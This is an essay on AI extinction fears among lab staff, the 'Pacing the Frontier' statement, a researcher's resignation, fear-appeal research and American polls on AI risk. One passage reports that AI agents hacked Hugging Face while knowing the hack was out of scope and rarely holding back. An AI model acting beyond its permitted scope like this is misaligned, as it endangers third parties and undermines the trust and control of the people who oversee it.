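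People who make models more capable have a weaker case for staying. Jacob Coxon did research at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. His work wasn't making anyone safer. Either company could probably have replaced him, so his leaving wouldn't slow it down much. The main effect his leaving could have was to let more people hear his reasons.

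Safety researchers can run out of time however hard they work. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in July that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. He expected them to eventually hit problems they would need more time to solve. No safety team can get that time on its own, which is largely why so many lab employees organized that month.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

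On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are, AI might improve too fast for people to understand or control, and the world may need the option to slow down. But competition makes it hard for any company or country to do so alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

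The AI workers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He thought they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list from launch day, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Amodei signed, along with four of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz found only Musk's xAI conspicuously missing. He also quotes Andrew Trask's rough estimate that nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with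 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Trask's headcounts come from LinkedIn and presumably include recruiters and salespeople, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher.

The statement doesn't mention extinction, give probabilities, describe the tools it calls for, or say when anyone should use them, so people with very different beliefs could sign it. Seventy signers left comments. Nate Kratzer of Meta wrote that the most likely outcomes are good, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace isn't yet dangerous. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban.

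Nate Soares welcomed the statement as progress but accused it of "softpedaling". The statement opens with the claim that AI could create a dramatically better future, but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares thought this an odd way to describe a field in which some experts see a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization and others see a chance above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. He also objected to the promise of better "security measures", which he considers futile once AI is rapidly improving itself. He would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control.

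Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought that far fewer people would have signed a statement that said "stop". He was probably right to put the signatures first. The signers were trying to show how many people who build AI want a way to slow it down, not to convince anyone of a particular p(doom), and a stronger text with 200 names would have done that less well. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the statement how worried its signers are.

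Several signers hoped it would help simply by being public. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in every lab, and in both China and the US, can see that the others also want to slow down. This is a practical answer to the personal kind of despair that McKinnon described. An engineer who assumes she is the only worried person in her company gains a reason to expect a slowdown when she sees a thousand other names, including her boss's.

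The statement asks for a specific action that governments could take and that would be useful even if the risk turned out to be modest, so it isn't doomism. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the gloomier forecasters, said the statement had made him more hopeful about which path the world would choose, which suggests that his pessimism is open to revision.

But signing was a fairly mild form of protest, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Critics suspected the labs of hyping their products or seeking regulatory capture. The Google engineer Robert O'Callahan replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that critics look for hidden motives partly because they would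 be frightened if the signers were sincere. That may be true of some critics, but he is speculating about their psychology, which worried people resent when critics do it to them.

### Coxon's resignation

*Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that one of the signers was Coxon, then 27, who had come across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school. On September 8 he resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly.

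Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) covers his less quoted posts, in which he wrote that a private company shouldn't be making such decisions from its Slack, and that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

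Coxon's charge was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

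Several colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers still had no reliable way to align AI, only methods that "nudge" it toward better behavior. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, said the same fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was but called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Within a week, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

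By September 13 the first post had 169 million views. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. He suggests that anger about data centers had made the audience receptive, and that the rest may be explained by an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held once enough others have done so.

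The two explanations differ on whether people already held the belief. The July comments suggest that lab employees did. Wolfe, for instance, had already written that many experts considered an explosion in AI capability plausible within two years. There is no similar record for most readers of Coxon's post, so the number of views is evidence of how far the fear spread but not of whether it is justified.

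Coxon told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly", and judged by his actions, he isn't a doomist. He proposed a policy, gave up money, and urged other researchers to ask themselves whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", a fatalistic view of the race that he was arguing against. Hubinger, who stayed, isn't a doomist either. The two disagree about where a worried person can do the most good.

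A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's post, like other doomsday posts, left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". This is partly fair, because Coxon told lab researchers to speak up and suggested a ban that only governments could impose, but gave the other hundred million or so people who saw the post very little to do.

### Campaigners and skeptics

Campaigners outside the labs ask for much more than the July signers did. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. Outsiders can ask for a prohibition without having to explain to a colleague why they still work at a lab, but politicians can more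 easily dismiss them as not knowing the technology.

Some researchers think the fear of extinction is misplaced. On his blog Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls Coxon sincere but puts the probability of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing". He doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself, because people still have to build the models and divide up resources, and because AI that is superhuman at mathematics and programming remains weak at intuition and creativity. He calls the likely result "lossy self-improvement", which is real but much less explosive than many lab researchers expect. He admits that their past forecasts were often better than his, but doesn't think this makes them right about what comes next.

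Lambert takes seriously the risk of AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks labs aren't watching their models closely enough, and he wants labs to be punished for crimes they commit by accident. People don't yet understand how AI works, but he rightly describes the doomist conclusion that they never will as "a form of giving up".

His reading of the Hugging Face hack is less convincing. He calls it "a huge win" that the agents were, loosely speaking, doing what people had told them to do. One of his readers replied that, according to a report by METR and the safety group Redwood Research, the agents knew that hacking the company was out of scope and very rarely held back because of it. An agent that ignores its limits to pursue a task is a problem even if the task is harmless.

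Other skeptics have heard similar warnings before. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong, which should make people wary of insiders who give short deadlines. Coxon, however, gave a looser deadline, the end of the decade, and didn't claim to be certain.

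### Distress, withdrawal and violence

The evidence that pessimism harms the people who hold it is mostly anecdotal. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were truly scared, not engaged in clever marketing. Clyde described himself as afraid, and Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought a way to slow down would help everyone "sleep a bit better at night". These remarks come from individuals who chose to speak publicly during an argument, and they don't show how many safety workers are distressed or whether distress makes them worse at their jobs. Yudkowsky partially burned out while he was still fairly hopeful, so pessimism may not have caused it.

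Fear may also make these researchers work harder. Kurth's account of practical anxiety would predict this, as long as they think their work can still affect the outcome. Thomas's offer to trade away his equity only makes sense if he thinks the odds can change.

The closest thing to a documented withdrawal is the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, in February 2026. His resignation letter warned "The world is in peril" and ended with a poem. PC Gamer, which mocked the letter, reported that he planned to "become invisible" and study poetry. He may have left out of despair, but he may also have been tired or wanted to study poetry for its own sake. Jim Miller's decision to put off brain surgery is a clearer example of changing a long-term plan because of an AI forecast, but it is also a single case, and Miller is an economist, not a lab employee.

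Pessimism may also have contributed to violence. Prosecutors have accused Daniel Moreno-Gama of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in April 2026. According to *On AI Doom*, by the blogger newellstreet, Moreno-Gama was carrying documents in which he argued that AI companies were driving humanity toward near-certain extinction. The blogger thinks these beliefs weren't far from those of leading figures in AI, and cites Amodei's figure of 25 percent and Musk's of 20 percent.

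But 25 percent is far from near-certain. Terrible measures look much more reasonable to someone who thinks everybody is about to die anyway, as the arithmetic about a billion deaths showed. Such an attack would make no sense even for someone who believed that, because OpenAI and its rivals would carry on without Altman. It also wouldn't be doomism in the strict sense, which gives nobody a reason to act. The danger comes from combining near-certainty of catastrophe with a desperate hope that some drastic act will help, a combination Yudkowsky warned his readers about in 2022. We can't tell from one accused man how common that combination is.

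### What people feel able to say

Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He added that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his whole post.

Outsiders can't check what people say in private, but some evidence supports this, including Marks's remark about senior employees. On launch day, 267 of the July statement's 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, even though their companies' leaders had signed or endorsed it. Others stressed that they were speaking in a personal capacity. Lichtenberg says talk of human extinction was for years outside the range of "career-safe" political speech.

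The statement is weaker evidence than it looks. Its text is much milder than Clyde's or Carroll's comments, but any text that a thousand people sign will be milder than the views of the most worried among them. The fear was also already public, because in 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a sentence about extinction. If executives soften anything, it is probably how likely and how near they think the danger is. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That is a serious warning, but a reader could easily miss that it might be about everyone's survival.

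People can have honest reasons for being guarded about their estimates. *Varieties of doom* is by a writer who decided to stop giving a p(doom) in public because of its possible effects, at least until he could explain that "doom" covers several morally very different outcomes. This is reasonable, since newspapers tend to repeat such numbers without the explanation. But if thoughtful people keep their estimates private, the public will hear mostly from those who don't mind being misunderstood.

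Doubt can also be hard to voice. Lambert says he and his friends outside the big labs agree that people at OpenAI and especially Anthropic work with "a religious energy", and that living among them distorts anyone's view of technical progress. This is gossip, and Mowshowitz objected to similar language when Amodei used it, but the pressure Lambert describes is plausible. He sees very little room for someone who takes AI's risks seriously without fearing extinction, because enthusiasts call such a person a doomer and the most worried people think they have missed the point.

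Fear of AI may now be the safer opinion for an employee's career at a company whose chief executive says AI could kill everyone. This could partly explain Marks's observation that senior people worry more. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a more safety-minded company, and they have probably hired and promoted people who share their concerns, so when its senior staff agree, their opinions aren't independent. An Anthropic employee who thought the danger was exaggerated would have had little to gain by saying so the day after Coxon resigned. The public replies to Coxon show that many insiders are sincerely afraid, but they don't reliably indicate how many are not.

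## Do frightening messages about AI lead the public to act or to give up?

Frightening messages usually push people slightly toward action, and there is little evidence that they make people give up. But most of the research is about subjects like smoking, vaccines and cancer, where the message recommends something the reader can do. Few people know what they could do about advanced AI. Polls from autumn 2026 show that the American public is worried and wants regulation, but they don't show how much effort people will make to get it.

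### Witte's theory

The best-known theory of frightening messages is the extended parallel process model, which communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain why such messages sometimes fail. Witte thinks people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

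People try to control a danger if they think they can protect themselves from it, and otherwise try to control their fear. A smoker who believes that quitting prevents cancer, and that she can quit, calls the helpline. One who has failed to quit five times may stop reading about cancer or decide that doctors exaggerate. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, describes controlling fear as distancing oneself emotionally from the risk or denying it.

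Someone with no response efficacy about AI thinks, like Carol, that no effort would lower the risk, and someone with no self-efficacy has the personal kind of despair that McKinnon described. A poster that reads "AI WILL KILL US ALL" gives people no reason to believe that anything would lower the risk or that they could help, so Witte's theory predicts that most people it frightens will avoid the subject.

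The theory is easy to abuse, because a campaigner can tell anyone who rejects a warning that they are only managing their fear, when that person may have found the warning unconvincing.

### What the experiments found

In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behavior. On average, people who received the frightening message were more persuaded by 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. If responses follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 percent of those who didn't. This effect is small, but it could still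 be worthwhile in a campaign that reaches millions.

As Witte's theory predicts, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages worked better when they assured people that the recommended action would work or that they could do it (d = 0.43, compared with 0.21 without that assurance). Messages without the assurance still worked about half as well, which contradicts a strong version of the theory, that fear without efficacy backfires. The researchers couldn't identify any circumstances in which frightening messages backfired overall. They also looked for a point at which a message becomes too frightening, but in the 21 samples that allowed a proper test, people responded about the same to very frightening messages as to moderately frightening ones.

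Results vary so much between individual studies that people can find support for almost any theory. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect with low efficacy (d = −0.01) and a large effect with high efficacy (0.81), as Witte would predict. In a 1987 experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, the message had a very large effect with no efficacy statement (1.42), but did not work when it only told people that they were capable of acting (−0.11).

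The best evidence for Witte's view comes from *Threatening communication* (2013). Peters, Ruiter and Kok thought most earlier tests were flawed, so they accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior rather than intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. They concluded that nobody should use threatening messages without first checking, in a pilot study, that the campaign raises efficacy. Their standard of evidence is better, but six studies are very few. Even on their account, fear without efficacy seems more useless than harmful.

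Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, asked which kind of efficacy information matters. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, they found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behavior, the only outcomes they examined. A frightening message was more persuasive when it told people that the recommended action works, but telling them that they were able to do it made no clear difference.

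| Content of the frightening message | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Says the recommended action works | 0.35 |
| Doesn't mention whether it works | 0.18 |
| Casts doubt on whether it works | 0.23 |
| Says people are able to do it | 0.29 |
| Doesn't mention whether they are able | 0.31 |
| Says it is hard to do | 0.09 |

Self-efficacy may still matter for AI despite this finding. Most people already know they can get a vaccine or use a condom, so telling them adds little, but they may have no idea how to influence an AI lab. Also, only one study in the collection varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy, so the researchers mostly had to compare messages from different experiments.

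The messages in this research that come closest to doomism are those that cast doubt on the recommended action. One warned readers about HIV and then pointed out that people can become infected even while using a condom. Messages like these still moved people slightly in the recommended direction. But they only suggested that the action doesn't always work, whereas a doomist message would claim that nothing will work and so wouldn't recommend any action. By the usual definition, that wouldn't count as a fear appeal, so these experiments can't show how it would affect people.

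Another reason for caution is that about 80 percent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health. The 11 comparisons about the environment or society had an average effect of only 0.06, although Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear difference between topics. Fear may work best when the recommended action protects the person who takes it. A further reason is that much of the research measures intentions, which are easier to change than behavior. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

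### The climate experiments

Climate change is a better comparison for AI than smoking is, because no individual can solve it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They assigned participants at random to one of the messages or to a control group, which read a passage from a literary text. One message was designed to induce negative emotions. The researchers then measured four things:

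- **Belief.** Participants rated statements such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity." The negative-emotion message didn't reduce belief, and neither did any of the others. The best of them, which made climate change feel closer to home, raised belief by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.
- **Policy support.** Again, no message reduced it. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised it most, by 2.6 points.
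- **Sharing.** Participants said whether they would post climate information on social media. The negative-emotion message was the clear winner, raising sharing by 12.1 percent.
- **Tree planting.** Participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each page. No message increased the number of trees, and the negative-emotion message appeared to reduce it.

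This result probably doesn't show that fear makes people post and then give up. Three other messages also appeared to reduce tree planting. One was the letter to a future generation, which seems unlikely to have caused despair because it increased policy support the most. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so some participants may just have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five messages increased tree planting. The negative-emotion message was not one of them, and some of the negative effects remained, so despair is still a possible explanation.

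People agreed to share a tip about how much eating less meat and dairy could cut emissions from food. Frightened people were therefore passing on something to do, which is itself a small action.

A more recent experiment suggests that moving people emotionally isn't enough to make them act. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents either a dry report about two possible climates in 2050, one bad and one good, or AI-written letters that described both in personal terms. Some letters seemed to come from the parents' own child, grown up. The letters increased parents' empathy for future generations, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or on whether they donated a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letters also made the good outcome seem less likely.

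That last result should worry anyone who writes vivid scenarios about AI, but it was exploratory. The researchers also analyzed only the 1,654 parents who had read about both futures. This left 659 parents in the group that read the dry report and 480 in the group that read letters from their own child, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

Messages could change opinions about AI more than opinions about climate change, because opinions about AI are newer and so far less partisan. People have argued about climate for decades, and participants in the 63-country experiment already believed in climate change strongly (an average of about 86 out of 100), which left little room for any message to raise their belief. But someone frightened about the climate can at least eat less meat or insulate a house, whereas almost everything an ordinary person can do about AI is political.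 Frightening people without making them feel they can help is therefore probably a bigger problem for AI.

### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers 89 people gave in anonymous surveys before and after the event.

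The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 participants didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 percent to 70, but this overstates the change because participants chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Newcomers changed their answers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

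The study had no control group. Its participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of the roughly 180 people in the room didn't complete both surveys. Some may have given higher numbers the second time because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. One of the study's two authors also co-wrote the book. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, and the study is still useful as a record of how quickly interested newcomers can change their minds, though it can't show that their new views were more accurate. After about an hour, newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates on a question that has divided specialists for years.

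Respondents answered on the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The survey therefore measured p0 from the earlier inequality, not p1, and its results don't show whether a person left the hall determined to campaign for a treaty or in despair. One hint that despair wasn't common is that the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. A convinced fatalist would have little reason to agree with that.

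Two other small studies of AI messages also didn't measure whether anyone went on to act. In the pilot study *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson (2025) gave 100 people about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People reported these changes themselves and may have tailored their answers to please the researcher. The second study, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, used short stories about AI and suggested that vivid ones, especially those with a human face, may raise concern more.

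### The case against leading with extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has failed to mobilize the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They consider extinction a real risk and want strong regulation, and several work for organizations that try to influence public opinion or policy on AI. But they point out that three years of prominent warnings after ChatGPT's release hadn't produced a mass movement. Few people searched the web for "AI extinction", even after the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

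They give three psychological reasons:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend themselves against such reminders by rejecting the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI improves faster and faster, feels unrealistic to them.
- People engage most with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

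The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested. Of their 248 samples, 89 received messages that explicitly mentioned death, and the theory's predictions about when such messages would work better or worse all failed. The argument about exponential growth is more plausible, but it applies to jobs as well, because someone who can't imagine AI improving quickly should also doubt that it will soon do their work.

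The point about personal experience is the most convincing. Trippenbach and colleagues consider an obvious counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which frightened Americans about nuclear war. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract to viewers, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, warnings about AI should become more effective as AI does more damage. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. People who warn about losing control of AI can now cite a real incident.

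In that test, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

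The method ranks the 18 messages against each other, so some theme would come first and another last whatever their actual effect on people. It also recorded how participants judged the messages, not whether they acted on them. The researchers' own focus groups cast doubt on the top theme, because people who feared for their jobs rarely connected this to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Worry about jobs may therefore be widespread and still put little pressure on governments.

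Children may be a better theme, since parents seldom think they should deal with such dangers alone. In a 1965 experiment on fear by Powell, one of the studies Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, a threat to listeners' families changed their attitudes a great deal (d = 0.84), a threat to the nation had no effect, and a threat to the listeners themselves backfired. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 30 people, so the experiment is very weak evidence for this idea.

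The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) supports the same conclusion by comparing a protest with a petition. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was dropped. The comparison isn't quite fair, because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest. But the town's residents also had high efficacy, since they knew who could stop the data center and that person or council had reason to listen to them. The London protesters were asking for an international agreement that nobody in the city could grant. The lower turnout in London may therefore have more to do with how little the protesters could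 expect to achieve than with extinction being an unpopular subject.

The same post claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, and credits the Seismic Foundation. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, two of whose authors work at the foundation, cites its research and other polling for a figure that is steady at around 60 percent. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither figure is good evidence that warnings have made the public more or less afraid.

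### The polls after September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown gave pollsters a reason to ask Americans directly about extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found 73 percent concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll from the same month in which about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Among 2024 voters, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60 percent of Trump's held this view, a small gap for American politics.

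September's warnings may not have caused much of this. According to Kestin and Soares, 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. YouGov and Quinnipiac asked different questions, so the two results can't show a trend. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good, little changed from March despite six months of hacking incidents, resignations and calls for a slowdown. But someone could easily become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life.

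Most Americans want AI to slow down, and fewer want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concludes this from its own poll, and the other polls mostly agree. The AP-NORC figures come from Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether AI is now advanced enough to pause development | 48% agreed |
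| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | What US companies should do, from four options | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The wording probably explains why 48 percent supported a pause in one poll and only 30 percent chose to stop in another. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down instead, and many people who would accept a pause presumably prefer slowing down. Those who chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll were supporting a halt only until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, which is much milder than the decades-long ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Amodei's idea of pacing is closer to what most people chose.

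But most Americans don't trust the people who proposed it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Yet only 26 percent in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. People can believe a company head who says AI is dangerous and still not trust him to make it safe, which would help explain why independent standards are so popular.

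### Is the public paralyzed?

Landymore describes 17 percent of Americans as "quite fatalistic" because they told Politico they were almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out. This confuses thinking that a catastrophe is likely with believing that nothing can be done to prevent it.

Quinnipiac's figures are hard to reconcile with widespread fatalism. If 73 percent are concerned about human survival and 86 percent want the government to set safety standards for AI companies, at least 59 percent must be in both groups, which is at least four in five of those concerned about survival. If fear had made most of them avoid the subject, as Witte's theory predicts for people who see no effective way to respond, they would probably have been less interested in regulation.

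Answering a pollster takes little effort, though, and people can support a rule without believing that it will work or that they can help bring it about. Some evidence suggests that many feel powerless. AP-NORC found that 67 percent disapprove of how Trump is handling AI, but few think either party would do better, so it isn't obvious whom a worried voter should vote for. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who mainly fears losing his job, expressed low self-efficacy when he told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know." He is one man, and these polls' main findings don't show how many others feel the same way.

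People's behavior is also hard to interpret. Three hundred protesters are very few, but most people who hold an opinion never march for it, and that doesn't mean fear has paralyzed them. AI also competes with other problems for people's attention. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. Someone who worries about AI but worries more about rent isn't a doomist. A movement also doesn't need most of the public. The 38 percent of American adults who are very concerned about human survival amount to roughly 100 million people. If one in a thousand of them called a member of Congress, Congress would receive about 100,000 calls.

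Researchers could test whether fear paralyzes people by showing one group a frightening message about AI, a second group the same message with evidence that a particular law would reduce the risk, and a third group something unrelated. They could then count how many people in each group took an opportunity to write to a representative or donate part of their payment. If fewer people acted in the first group than in the third, fear alone would be making people give up. If slightly more acted in the first group, and more still in the second, the results would resemble those for smoking and vaccines. Until there is good data on this, campaigners can reasonably apply the health research by following a frightening message with something specific that would help and a reason to believe it would.

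## Does talk of extinction take attention and money from other AI problems?

Talk of extinction probably hasn't taken much attention or money from other AI problems so far. People who read about extinction don't become less concerned about bias or job losses, and newspapers cover such harms far more often. The effect on funding is harder to trace, but although donors expect to give AI safety nearly $2 billion in 2026, there is little sign that this comes out of funding for research on fairness, privacy or work.

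The complaint spread in 2023, after the letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper about how the public debates risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial from that June: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Janet Haven told US senators that hypothetical dangers "should not distract Congress" from the harms Americans suffer today.

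Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from other AI problems may mean one or more of three things: that it displaces public concern, the attention of journalists and politicians, or money. A person can worry about two problems at once, but a hearing has a fixed number of hours, and money a donor gives to one cause can't also go to another.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from versions in the press. According to this argument, talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they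 found no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They also point out that extra investment could pay for work on present harms. They aren't neutral, since one of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but their point about ChatGPT is a good one.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes with AI safety, describes two ways warnings about extinction could affect funding. He uses "AI ethics" to mean the study of present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. If the two fields share a fixed pool of money, every dollar for safety is a dollar less for ethics. But warnings might also enlarge the pool. Suppose they bring safety an extra $100 million. If total funding for both fields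 rises by $150 million, ethics gains $50 million, and if the total rises by only $60 million, ethics loses $40 million.

Nobody can observe how much money AI ethics would have received without the warnings about extinction. Its funding could grow every year and still be less than that amount.

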